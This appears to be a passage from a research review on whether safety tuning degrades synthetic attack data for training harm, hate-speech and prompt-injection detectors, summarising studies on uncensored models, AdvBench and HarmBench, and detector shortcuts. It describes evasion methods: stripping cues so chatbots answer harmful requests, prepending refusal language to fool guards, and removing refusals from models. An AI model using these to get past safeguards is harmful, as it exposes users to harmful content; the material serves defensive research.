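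*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) links softening to detector performance. The researchers took four collections of posts from social media and gaming chats, replaced half of the labelled training data in each with generated examples, and trained small classifiers on the result. They measured F1 on the hateful classes, a score that combines recall with the share of flagged posts that are hateful. For a classifier built on BERT, an older language model, F1 averaged 44.0 with no generated examples. It rose to 46.7 with examples from the researchers' own generator, a small network trained on real toxic posts, but fell to 42.7 with examples from GPT-4.1 and 43.9 with examples from GPT-4o.

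Li and colleagues hypothesise that moderation and alignment make chatbots reluctant to write explicitly toxic text, so the examples they produce are fluent but toned down. They did not test this. They ran an automatic toxicity scorer on the output of their own generator and an older one of the same type, but not on the chatbots' texts.

Some of Li and colleagues' results fit the explanation poorly. With a second classifier, GPT-4o's examples gave the best score of any method on one of the four collections. Mistral, which they describe as not tightly moderated, did about as well as Llama 3.2 on the BERT classifier (44.4 to 45.5, depending on the method, against 45.3). They suggest that Mistral may have picked up a bias towards politeness from instruction tuning, which is a different cause from safety tuning. The models were also small. If the paper's links are right, "GPT-4.1" was the nano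 version, and the Llama model was a one-billion-parameter base model with no safety tuning to explain its results.

### Loss of variety

If a generator keeps writing the same few attacks, training a detector on a thousand examples may work little better than training it on a hundred. Tuning reduces the variety of what a model writes. The question is whether the safety part of the tuning is responsible.

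Developers usually tune a model in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, often by a method called DPO, it learns to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may follow. Some developers publish the version of the model from each stage, so researchers can see at which stage its answers become less varied.

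*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two models trained from the same base model, one to reason at length and the other to answer directly. Across 15 tasks, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's output variety from the reasoning model and 38% from the other. The researchers link the larger loss to the use of example answers from only two teacher models, a factor unrelated to safety.

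The training stage that reduces variety most also differs between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of likely next words at each point, while the open model OLMo 2 wrote stories. In the version with 7 billion parameters, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 42.3% and preference tuning by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, preference tuning cut it more, by 25.6% against 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and suggests that the convergence may start earlier, in the base model.

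A developer can put refusals into the supervised data or the preference data, alongside mathematics, code and small talk, so none of these stages is devoted to safety. To isolate the effect of safety tuning, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the refusals and compare the attacks each version writes. The studies show that tuning as a whole narrows what a model writes, at least for stories, mathematics and general questions. A helpful-only model goes through much of the same tuning, so it probably loses much of the same variety.

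Better prompts can restore some variety to the attacks a safety-tuned model writes. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for hostile texts with and without a character profile, then measured the average distance in meaning between the texts, where 0 means no difference. Adding the profiles raised the average distance from 0.42 to 0.58.

### Assistants in the role of the user

To write a whole conversation, the generator also has to write the user's messages, and research on harmless conversations suggests that assistant models do this badly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with human ones in customer-service tasks. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of the human customers' messages. The simulated customers also volunteered all the relevant information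 at the start, put up with the service agent's mistakes and never became truly frustrated. This made the agent's job easier, and it succeeded up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, compared with 63.6% with human ones.

A simulated attacker with these habits would explain the whole plan in the first message and accept a refusal graciously. But the people AI companies banned often withheld their purpose, split the job into pieces and tried again after a refusal.

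Assistant training in general, rather than safety tuning specifically, probably causes models to write cooperative, well-structured messages when they simulate users, since a model playing a customer who wants a refund has nothing to refuse. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) attributes these messages to training that aims to produce perfect assistants. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models as poor proxies for human users. According to *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), simulators write long, polite, explanation-heavy messages even when told to speak as someone else.

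A helpful-only model may not solve this problem, because it is also an assistant. Training a model to write the user's side of the conversation might solve it. *Flipping the Dialogue* introduces such a model, UserLM-8b, which was trained on users' messages in WildChat and phrases requests more indirectly, as people do. It was tested on coding and mathematics, and playing a fraudster may be harder.

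When a model lists single requests, they tend to be too short, though the same sort of model can be too wordy when it plays a user. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a "short-prompt bias" in harmful prompts generated without controls, and corrects it by giving each prompt a target length.

### Which attack data suffer most

The evidence that safety tuning distorts what a model writes is strongest for harmful responses and weakest for requests. For its guard model, the Qwen team at Alibaba had language models expand a set of example requests into many more harmful ones, but it used base models for harmful responses because safety-tuned ones "rarely generate unsafe output" (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The hateful monologues in *PersonaHate* count as responses here, since they are harmful content and not requests for it.

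Safety-tuned models will write harmful requests when the developer says the requests are for a safety test or a filter. For *The Safety Operator* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 pairs of prompts, each containing a harmful request and a harmless one that uses the same sensitive words. The harmful requests cover subjects such as malware, fraud and weapons. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) notes that GPT-4 wrote the prompts in WildJailbreak, a widely used safety dataset. In 2023, researchers obtained a test set of 317 harmful prompts from GPT-4.

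These examples show that the models comply, but not that the requests they write are realistic. Where the requests look artificial, the developer's instructions are often enough to explain why. *The Safety Operator* asked for direct commands of 12–14 words to match an existing benchmark, so its prompts are much shorter than the average prompt in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The Qwen team told its generators to work particular keywords into some requests, which makes the subject of those requests obvious. A helpful-only model given the same instructions would presumably write much the same thing.

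There is better evidence that safety tuning makes harmful responses rarer than that it softens them. Dataset builders report that tuned models rarely produce harmful answers, but we can't tell from this how the few they do produce differ from the answers a real misuser would get. Those few can be fairly lifelike. When Zhang and colleagues showed people a sample of 400 texts from all their generators, the readers took 59% for human writing and rated the texts' naturalness 4.06 out of 5, against 4.47 for real posts.

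An output detector usually screens the responses of a safety-tuned model, so realistic training examples should resemble the harmful responses that model gives when its safety training fails. Those may well contain warnings and hedges. A detector trained only on a base model's blunt answers could miss them, and Yin and colleagues found that existing guard models perform poorly on less severe responses. Softened examples are therefore useful for training, as long as the dataset also contains severe ones.

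Conversations come between the two. The distortion is large and well measured, at least for harmless tasks, but assistant training seems a likelier cause than safety tuning. The refusals in Sun and colleagues' tests show that safety tuning can leave large gaps in records of agents' actions. There is much less evidence about whether a cautious agent's completed records differ from those of a less cautious one.

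## Whether removing refusals makes generated attacks more realistic

If safety tuning makes generated attacks less realistic, a model that does not refuse should write more realistic ones. A researcher could test this by giving the same prompts to two versions of one model, with and without refusals, training a detector on each set of answers, and testing both detectors on the same real attacks. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. The closest experiments each lack at least one part of this test, and almost all of them concern insults and hate speech, which are easier to collect and score than fraud or hacking.

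### Toxic sentences from models with refusals disabled

Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, studied detoxification, which means rewriting an offensive sentence as an inoffensive one with the same meaning. A model learns this from pairs of toxic and neutral sentences. The researchers took the neutral sentences from ParaDetox, a dataset of human-written pairs, and used five open models with their refusals disabled as generators to write new toxic counterparts. They trained the same small rewriting model on each generator's pairs and on the original human pairs, then tested every version on human-written toxic sentences from ParaDetox. In a second, harder setting, the generators wrote toxic versions of negative film reviews from the SST-2 collection.

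Three automatic measures score each rewritten sentence. Style accuracy (STA) is whether a classifier finds the sentence non-toxic, similarity (SIM) is how much of the original meaning survives, and fluency (FL) is whether the sentence reads as acceptable English. The joint score multiplies the three for each sentence and averages over all N sentences:

J = (1/N) Σᵢ STAᵢ × SIMᵢ × FLᵢ

Because the three scores are multiplied, a rewrite has to do well on all of them. Deleting the whole sentence would remove the insult but also the meaning, so it would score almost zero.

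| Neutral text from | Toxic text by | Joint score | Distinct insults in training data | Distinct insults left after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | People | 0.481 | 390 | 34 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 8B | 0.434 | 342 | 45 |
| ParaDetox | Llama 3 70B | 0.451 | 293 | 37 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 8B | 0.428 | 320 | 45 |
| ParaDetox | Qwen3 32B | 0.455 | 367 | 36 |
| ParaDetox | Cogito v1 8B | 0.459 | 310 | 36 |
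| Film reviews | Llama 3 8B | 0.322 | 353 | 42 |
| Film reviews | Llama 3 70B | 0.362 | 326 | 47 |
| Film reviews | Qwen3 8B | 0.349 | 363 | 49 |
| Film reviews | Qwen3 32B | 0.338 | 386 | 40 |
| Film reviews | Cogito v1 8B | 0.334 | 371 | 40 |

Models trained on human data scored higher in every comparison. When the generated data started from ParaDetox, models trained on it scored 0.022 to 0.053 points lower, a drop of 5% to 11%. When it started from film reviews, they scored 0.119 to 0.159 points lower, a drop of up to a third. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 in place of human readers to judge the rewrites, and it chose those of the model trained on human data in 51% to 62% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie.

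The large drop in the film-review results probably has little to do with how realistic the insults were. Style accuracy ranged from 0.812 to 0.875, not far below the 0.889 for human data. Similarity fell much further, from 0.634 to between 0.472 and 0.559, and fluency fell somewhat. These models were trained on film reviews and tested on internet comments, so the subject changed as well as the author. The ParaDetox rows are the fairer test, and the gap there is modest.

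Pletenev and colleagues attribute the gap to the generated text's narrow vocabulary. The human data contain 390 distinct insults, compared with 293 to 386 in the generated sets. The generated text also repeated a few words heavily. Qwen3 32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appears 6,080 times.

Their own table doesn't fit this explanation very well. Llama 3 70B had the fewest distinct insults of any generator, yet its data beat those of Llama 3 8B in both settings. Among the film-review sets, it had the smallest vocabulary and the best score. Qwen3 32B, in the same setting, came within four insults of the human count but scored only 0.338. Repetition doesn't explain the results any better. The top swear word makes up 56% of the five most common in Qwen3 32B's ParaDetox data, against 41% for Llama 3 8B and 42% for people, yet the rewriting model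 learned more from Qwen's data than from Llama's. The generated data are more repetitive in places, but something other than the number of insults must account for much of the gap. One possible cause is the prompt, which asked the generators to add profanity where possible, whereas plenty of the offensive comments people write contain no swearing.

The trouble does seem to come from the toxic half of the pair. Pletenev and colleagues describe earlier work in which similar models wrote the neutral halves for real toxic sentences, and the results were comparable to fully human data.

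Every generator in the experiment had its refusals disabled, but this was not enough for the generated data to match human data. The experiment can't show whether disabling refusals helped, because no safety-tuned version of Llama or Qwen wrote the same sentences for comparison. The human data also had an advantage, since they came from the same collection as the test sentences. The results may not apply to detection, because a rewriting model has to find the offensive words and repair the sentence around them, while a detector only has to recognize that a sentence is offensive. A detector might do fine with a smaller stock of examples, but it could equally do worse by learning to flag one overused swear word.

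Still, the result is evidence against the claim that removing refusals is enough to make generated attacks realistic. The rest of the model's assistant training remains, and it also reduces variety.

### Prompting and fine-tuning in *ToxiLab*

*ToxiLab* (2024) compared generators that were more and less willing to comply. Hui, Guo and colleagues asked six open models for harmful text and counted how often each produced a valid example. They used five datasets, covering hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and political attacks on public figures.

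For some models, success depended heavily on the subject. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 succeeded at least 85% of the time with political content and at most 10% of the time with hate. Gemma succeeded with at least half of the political examples and refused the hateful ones outright. Mistral and Vicuna, both known for light or absent safety training, succeeded often with both subjects. Mistral succeeded at least 85% of the time with each, and Vicuna at least 70% of the time with political content and at least 85% with hate.

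Hui and colleagues attribute the failures to safety alignment. This is convincing for Llama 2 and Gemma, since each model could do one task but not the other. It is less convincing for Bloom, which also succeeded with at most 10% of the hateful examples. Bloom's developers never trained it to refuse, so it may just have been bad at the task.

The researchers then trained a small classifier on the generated data and tested it on 2,500 examples from each dataset. They compared prompted models with a Mistral model they had fine-tuned on a mixture of real hateful, sexual and violent texts. They reported F1 scores.

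| Category | Mistral, prompted | GPT-4, prompted | Mistral, fine-tuned on the mixture | The same, with GPT-written examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.608 | 0.628 | 0.672 | 0.667 |
| Sexual content | 0.534 | 0.591 or 0.628 | 0.835 | 0.802 |
| Violence | 0.700 | 0.649 | 0.713 | 0.702 |
| Self-harm | 0.560 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.788 |
| Political | 0.906 | not tested | 0.929 | not tested |

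(The fine-tuned columns are for five passes through the training data. Hui and colleagues give two different figures for GPT-4 on sexual content; the higher one is identical to its score for hate and may be a copying error.)

GPT-4 was heavily safety-tuned by the standards of the time, but its examples produced a better classifier than those from Mistral, the more compliant model, in three of the four categories where both appear. GPT-4 was also far larger and more capable, which may have offset the effect of its safety tuning.

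Fine-tuning helped a great deal with sexual content, somewhat with hate and hardly at all with violence. Hui and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that fine-tuned generators consistently beat prompted ones. Fine-tuning on hateful texts alone gave F1 scores of 0.540 to 0.590 for hate, depending on the number of passes, all below the 0.608 from plain prompting. The mixture also made self-harm detection slightly worse. That score rose to 0.788 only when the researchers added examples written by a GPT model, so in this one category the biggest improvement came from a safety-tuned generator.

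Even where fine-tuning helped, the reason is unclear. It may have made Mistral more likely to write harmful text, but it also trained Mistral on real texts from the same collections as the test data. A generator trained on a collection can copy its topics and slang, which would raise the score even if refusals did not change. Fine-tuning also did not remove all assistant-like behavior. Hui and colleagues list an erroneous output that reads, "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite."

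### Detectors trained on data from cautious models

The tests above ask whether a more compliant generator is better. Another approach is to ask whether the less compliant ones are good enough.

Li and colleagues found that their hate speech classifiers mostly did worse with examples from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o than with Mistral's, but they also prompted the models differently. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Llama received specially crafted prompts because of their tight moderation, while Mistral received simpler ones, in one case with five real examples of each kind of toxic post. Those examples made about as much difference as the choice of model. With a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa, they raised the average F1 for Mistral's data from 46.6 to 47.9. GPT-4o's data reached 47.0, and data from an older program that reworded real toxic posts reached 47.3. Because the gaps are so small and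 the prompts so different, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of refusals.

*PersonaHate* is stronger evidence that models with their refusals intact can supply useful training data, since none of its eight generators was an uncensored model. Zhang and colleagues drew a balanced training set of 67,452 texts from the pooled output and trained several small detectors on it. The best averaged an F1 of 77.5 on four outside benchmarks, compared with 74.3 for Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, and 78.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 prompted as a judge.

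The best detector scored 88.9 on the one benchmark written by language models and between 70.9 and 78.8 on the other three, which consist of posts by people. It may have learned some habits of machine-written hate speech, or the human benchmarks may just be harder and more inconsistently labelled. Llama Guard 3, which was not trained on this data, also did best on the machine-written benchmark.

Better evidence comes from detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested before and after adding their data. Four of these had already been trained on existing collections of toxic or hateful text. Further training on generated examples raised their F1 on the machine-written benchmark by 4.4 to 11.4 points. Each detector's average change across the three human-written benchmarks ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.0. Most of the improvement reported for these four detectors is therefore in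 recognising machine-written hate.

The results were better for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model. Its average on the human benchmarks rose by 7.7 points, about the same as its gain of 7.5 on the machine-written one. In a test on six newer topics, such as hostility over masks and vaccines, 540 generated examples raised its F1 from 61.0 to 76.7. Generated data seem to help a model that has never been trained for the task much more than one that has already learned from human posts. Some of the gain may come from learning how the benchmarks separate hateful text from merely unpleasant text, which doesn't require realistic examples.

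*PersonaHate* is also an imperfect test of cautious generators. The three commercial models wrote only about 5% of the hateful texts, so the detectors learned to recognize hate mostly from the open models' output. More than half of the character profiles in the prompts came from real 4chan posts, which gave the generators a lot of help in portraying how hateful people think. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results do not show that synthetic data alone captures real hate speech.

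The results give one reason to keep a cautious generator. Claude 3 Haiku wrote 2.4% of the usable texts, but its texts were the closest match for 5.8% of the sampled range of meanings in the pool. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 19.5% and covered 22.4%. This measure favors small samples, because the first few texts from any source are the least likely to repeat each other, and the figures include harmless texts as well as hateful ones. But with the number of training examples held constant, detectors trained on all eight generators did better than detectors trained on one. A developer might therefore do better with several safety-tuned models than with one uncensored model.

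### What else changes along with the refusals

Even if attacks from a popular uncensored model trained a worse detector than attacks from a leading safety-tuned one, this would not show that refusals are harmless, because the two models would differ in other ways.

The most obvious difference is size. In the survey by 10a Labs, 41% of the entries for *Uncensored Open-weight Models* had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. The most capable safety-tuned models are much larger. Pletenev and colleagues' results suggest how much this might matter. Moving from the small to the large version of the same family raised the joint score on ParaDetox by 0.017 for Llama and 0.027 for Qwen, which is close to the 0.022 gap between the best generated data and human data. Larger models did not always score higher, though. Qwen's score fell with size in the film-review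 setting, and the best ParaDetox generator was an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason.

Removing refusals can also damage a model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four reasoning models on demanding but harmless benchmarks. With two exceptions, they did worse without their refusals, typically by a relative 5–30%. The damage varies with the model and the procedure. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) found that Llama-based models lost little general ability, while some others lost more. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) found changes in general ability of between −4.2 and +0.9 points across 42 models, many of which still refused some harmful requests. Weaker reasoning would probably matter little for attack data such as one-line insults, but more for scams that have to stay consistent over twenty messages.

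Removing a model's refusals can change its behavior even if it keeps its abilities. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) used a decision task unrelated to safety. The original models, from two families, made 10,800 decisions without refusing once. The uncensored versions still made measurably different decisions, and the direction of the change depended on the model. If an uncensored generator writes a bolder fraudster than the original does, the boldness may be a side effect of the editing, unrelated to how real fraudsters behave.

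Uncensored models also refuse some unsafe prompts. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. Counting partial answers, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. (The preprint gave 74.1% and 18.8%.) Another 3.2% of the modified models' responses were nonsense or errors, which the unmodified models never produced. One unmodified model complied with 39% of the prompts.

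If the only problem is quantity, a developer can easily make up for refusals by sending more prompts. Getting 1,000 answers would take about 1,250 prompts to a generator that complies 80% of the time and about 5,200 to one that complies 19.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues spent roughly $120 on commercial models, plus about 40 hours of GPU time, to get 791,283 usable texts. An uncensored model is still more convenient. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* used one to write 100 questions, with answers, in each of ten harmful categories, and noted that jailbreaks were unnecessary.

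Refusals do more harm when they eliminate a whole category, because extra prompts cannot fill the gap. Sokhansanj's results suggest where this happens. Compliance with harmful instructions, including fraud and phishing scripts, rose from almost nothing in the unmodified models to more than 75% in the modified ones. Compliance rose least for prompts about bias and stereotypes, which remained the category the modified models were most reluctant to answer.

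The experiments on toxic text were the least likely to find a benefit from removing refusals, because hate speech is the closest match to the category where removal changed the models' compliance least. If uncensored generators make better attack data, the benefit should be easiest to see in answers that give working help with fraud or malware, but none of these experiments trained a detector on such answers. Some developers generate attack data with helpful-only models, which never had refusals to remove and so avoid the damage that editing can cause, but outsiders can't run the comparison on them.

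## What detectors learn from red-teaming datasets

Researchers who train detectors often pool public red-teaming datasets, many of which were built to test whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. Two of the most widely used are AdvBench, with 520 short harmful instructions, and HarmBench, with 510 harmful tasks. Other datasets reuse some of their prompts. StrongREJECT, a later test of refusals, takes 25 of its 313 prompts from AdvBench. Any peculiarity of these two collections can therefore end up in a detector's training data, test data, or both.

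### Overt wording and near-copies

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) audited AdvBench and the 200 HarmBench tasks most like it. Among the most frequent words and phrases, they found many "triggering cues", which have overtly harmful connotations. Some cues, such as "steal", are negative in themselves, while others, such as "without getting caught", become incriminating in context. The evidence is a set of word clouds, which show that these cues are common but not what share of the prompts contain one.

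The researchers also measured repetition. They used a small language model to turn each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared every pair of vectors u and v by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. A prompt counted as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold. Over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were duplicates at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates than AdvBench, with 16% at 0.85, compared with 3.5% for its GSM8K sample.

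The comparison with GSM8K is a little unfair. A word problem usually runs to several sentences with its own names and numbers, while AdvBench prompts are single lines that often open the same way, so they would look somewhat alike even if they asked for different things. It is harder to explain away the figures at 0.95 and 0.99. When Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of near-copies, using a threshold of 0.9, they had 207 of AdvBench's 520 left. (They kept all 200 HarmBench tasks, although they also report that only about 85% of them were unique at that threshold.)

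Near-copies inflate a detector's score when its training and test prompts come from the same dataset. Suppose a developer trains on a random 80% of AdvBench and tests on the rest. If a test prompt has one near-copy, there is about an 80% chance that the copy is in the training data. At the 0.95 threshold, 45% of prompts have a near-copy, so at least 0.45 × 0.8 = 36% of the test prompts would have one in the training data. A detector could therefore get more than a third of the test right by memorizing its training prompts.

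Ten chatbots refused most of the requests in their original form but answered most of them after Golchin and Wetter removed the triggering cues while trying to keep each request's purpose. Because this result concerns refusals, detectors need to be tested separately.

### Do real misusers avoid overt language?

Golchin and Wetter call the datasets unrealistic, arguing that even minimally skilled bad actors rarely write so openly. They cite older work on computer security and on attacks against machine learning, but they don't compare the datasets with records of misuse.

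The companies' threat reports only partly support them. The propagandists, the buyer evading export controls and the hacker who claimed to be in a competition did not need to use incriminating words. But the malware developer OpenAI described began by asking outright for malicious code, and one of the Iranian actors Anthropic described was just as open.

Golchin and Wetter also expect real attacks to differ from everyday prompts. This fits the records less well, since the requests in Google's 2026 report and the toxic messages in Creo and colleagues' study mostly resemble ordinary ones. Repetition can also be realistic, since many WildChat users pasted the same few jailbreaks. But those users were copying prompts that had worked for somebody, whereas AdvBench rewords the same few requests.

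AdvBench resembles one kind of real misuse, the blunt first attempt. A detector has to catch those attempts, but it also needs training on disguised requests.

### Who wrote the overt prompts

Safety tuning can't explain the overt wording of either dataset, because no safety-tuned model wrote them. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, created AdvBench with an uncensored version of Vicuna. They wrote 50 harmful instructions themselves, then repeatedly showed the model five of these, chosen at random, and asked for ten new ones. This procedure probably also explains much of the repetition, because getting 520 instructions takes dozens of rounds and every round drew on the same 50 examples.

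Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed the harmful tasks in *HarmBench* by hand, guided by GPT-4's summary of four AI companies' usage policies. They modelled the 200 standard tasks, which Golchin and Wetter audited, on AdvBench and another existing dataset. The audit left out another 100 tasks that come with a background text, which Mazeika and colleagues consider more realistic. One of the researchers searched Google for samples of 20 tasks each and found that half of the AdvBench tasks were easy to accomplish with a search engine, but none of those with a background text were.

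HarmBench's selection rules also favour overt requests. Mazeika and colleagues removed or altered any task that many people might want done for innocent reasons. Their example is writing encryption functions, which security software needs as much as ransomware does. The rule makes sense for a test of refusals, because a chatbot shouldn't be penalised for helping a programmer. But much of the threat activity that OpenAI describes consists of such dual-purpose requests, and HarmBench provides no examples of them labelled as attacks for training or testing a detector.

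An uncensored model imitating people and people working alone both produced overt wording, so it is not peculiar to safety-tuned generators. The purpose of the datasets seems a better explanation, since a prompt that tests refusal has to be clearly harmful. A safety-tuned model given Zou and colleagues' instructions might have written prompts that were more overt or less so, but nobody appears to have run that comparison. Either way, a developer who asks an uncensored model for more prompts like AdvBench's should expect the same cues.

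### Trigger words and false alarms

Prompt-injection detectors are the clearest example of how a quirk in the data becomes an error. In a classic injection, the attacker tells a model to ignore its previous instructions, so words like "ignore" are common in the attack examples and rare in the harmless ones. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes two similar patterns in the data used to train defences. Injected text tends to come at the end of the input, and security-related tasks appear more often in attacks than in harmless examples.

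An invented example shows why a detector would come to rely on such a word. Suppose that it appears in 60% of attacks and 1% of harmless prompts, and that the training data contain equal numbers of each. Among training prompts with the word, the share of attacks is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.01) = 98%

Flagging the word is almost always right in training. In use, suppose that one prompt in a thousand is an attack. The share is then

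(0.001 × 0.6) / (0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 6%

The word is still evidence of an attack, but 94% of the prompts that contain it are harmless. The detector would also miss the 40% of attacks that don't use the word, unless it had learned to recognize them some other way.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test for this error, called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a harmless collection and in a collection of attacks, and calculated the difference in rank for each word w:

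Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

R_b is the word's frequency rank in the harmless data and R_m is its rank in the attacks, with rank 1 the most frequent. A large positive R_b − R_m means the word is much more prominent in attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human evaluators narrowed the list to 113 words, and GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of them. Li and Liu tested four open-source injection detectors on these sentences, and each detector let through at most 60% of them.

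*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on the 113 sentences that had three trigger words each, with and without those words. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each detector rejected.

| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts | Prompts with three trigger words | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
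| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the trigger words cut ProtectAI v2's false alarms from about 61 prompts to about 27, so it clearly depended on them. PromptGuard 2 made few errors, and removing the words eliminated nearly all of them. Trigger words explain the other three detectors' errors less well. LakeraGuard rejected 49 percentage points more of these prompts than of ordinary ones, but removing the words undid only 11 of those points, so something else about the sentences must have caused the rest. Deepset rejects most harmless prompts whatever they contain. Fomin found the same in a different mix of data, where Deepset wrongly flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. The paper's statement that removing the words "sharply reduces"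 rejections therefore holds for two of the five detectors.

LakeraGuard's result also conflicts with Li and Liu's 2024 finding that it handled NotInject well. The commercial product may have changed since then, and the later test used only the sentences with three trigger words, which may be the hardest.

Models can also use a text's position as a shortcut. Li, Yu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3 trained with StruQ, a method that teaches chatbots to resist injections, by giving it two harmless exam questions per prompt. It refused 6% of the questions that came first and 90% of those that came second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original Llama 3. Although this model is a chatbot rather than a detector, it learned from the same kind of data, in which the attack usually comes last.

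Newer guard models do much better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the false positive rate on sentences with three trigger words ranged from 0% for two guards to 10.6% for IBM's Granite. However, these guards check for harmful content in general, and a guard that doesn't check for injections is unlikely to flag the word "ignore". Li and Liu saw this with Llama Guard 3, which allowed most of the harmless sentences but did poorly at detecting actual injections.

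Li and Liu also trained their own detector to avoid the error. They ran the detector on each entry in its vocabulary separately, noted which ones it flagged as attacks, and had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those entries. After retraining on these sentences, the detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary harmless prompts and NotInject. But GPT-4o-mini had also written NotInject, following the same instructions, so the NotInject part of the score is close to a test on data from the same source as the extra training sentences. The method may work less well on harmless sentences that people write.

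### Probes that learn how a request is phrased

The simplest shortcut a detector can learn is to look for trigger words. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, also learn the form of a sentence. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using activations from the end of the prompt. Accuracy was above 98% on test prompts from the same sources. They then trained probes on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and one of two sets of harmful questions, and tested them on harmful prompts from other datasets. Across seven models, these probes caught between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench prompts and between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench prompts.

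Scores near zero are odd, because a probe guessing at random would catch about half. They are possibly so low because the harmful training examples were mostly questions, while the harmless ones were mostly commands. AdvBench consists of commands, so a probe that had learned to tell questions from commands would label nearly all of it harmless.

To find out what the probes were using, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. GPT-4o then rephrased them without changing their meaning, and the false positive rate fell to 17% or less. Both sets were harmless, so the probes must have been reacting to the phrasing.

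A much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes in same-source tests, usually with more than 95% accuracy. If word counts are enough to separate the harmful examples in these datasets from the harmless ones, a detector can do well in training without learning anything more.

When asked directly whether prompts in the same datasets were harmful, three of the probed models were right at least 96.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but that the probes fail to use this understanding. However, they report this test only for the original prompts, which kept all their cues, and not for the harmless versions that fooled the probes. The models may have relied on some of the same cues as the probes.

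One of their comparisons concerns safety tuning in the model being probed, not in a model that generates attacks. They trained probes on three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, then tested the probes on AdvBench. Accuracy was 33.1%, 46.7% and 45.7% for the base models and 34.2%, 41.7% and 43.4% for the tuned ones. Tuning made little difference, so the low accuracy seems to come from the probes' training data or from the method.

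### When the label depends on the generator

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces one shortcut, treating refusals as safe, to the use of different models to generate harmful and harmless answers. Developers of guard models often take harmful answers from models without safety training, while a safety-tuned model readily supplies harmless ones by refusing. The paper examines two datasets that fit this pattern. WildGuardMix has 21,286 answers to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful.

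Those labels are probably right, since most refusals are harmless. But the data lack answers that combine refusal language with harmful content, such as an apology followed by the dangerous instructions. A guard trained on these data can therefore do well by treating any refusal language as a sign of safety.

Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models on harmful answers with added refusal language and, for comparison, on the same answers with unrelated sentences added. Guards trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train were much more likely to change their verdict to harmless when refusal language was added. For two guards trained on *Aegis2.0* or data derived from it, refusal language had barely more effect than the unrelated sentences. *Aegis2.0* had been supplemented with varied refusals and redirections. The comparison between guards isn't controlled, because they also differ in size and base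 model, and smaller guards were generally more vulnerable. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose training data are not public, were also vulnerable to refusal language.

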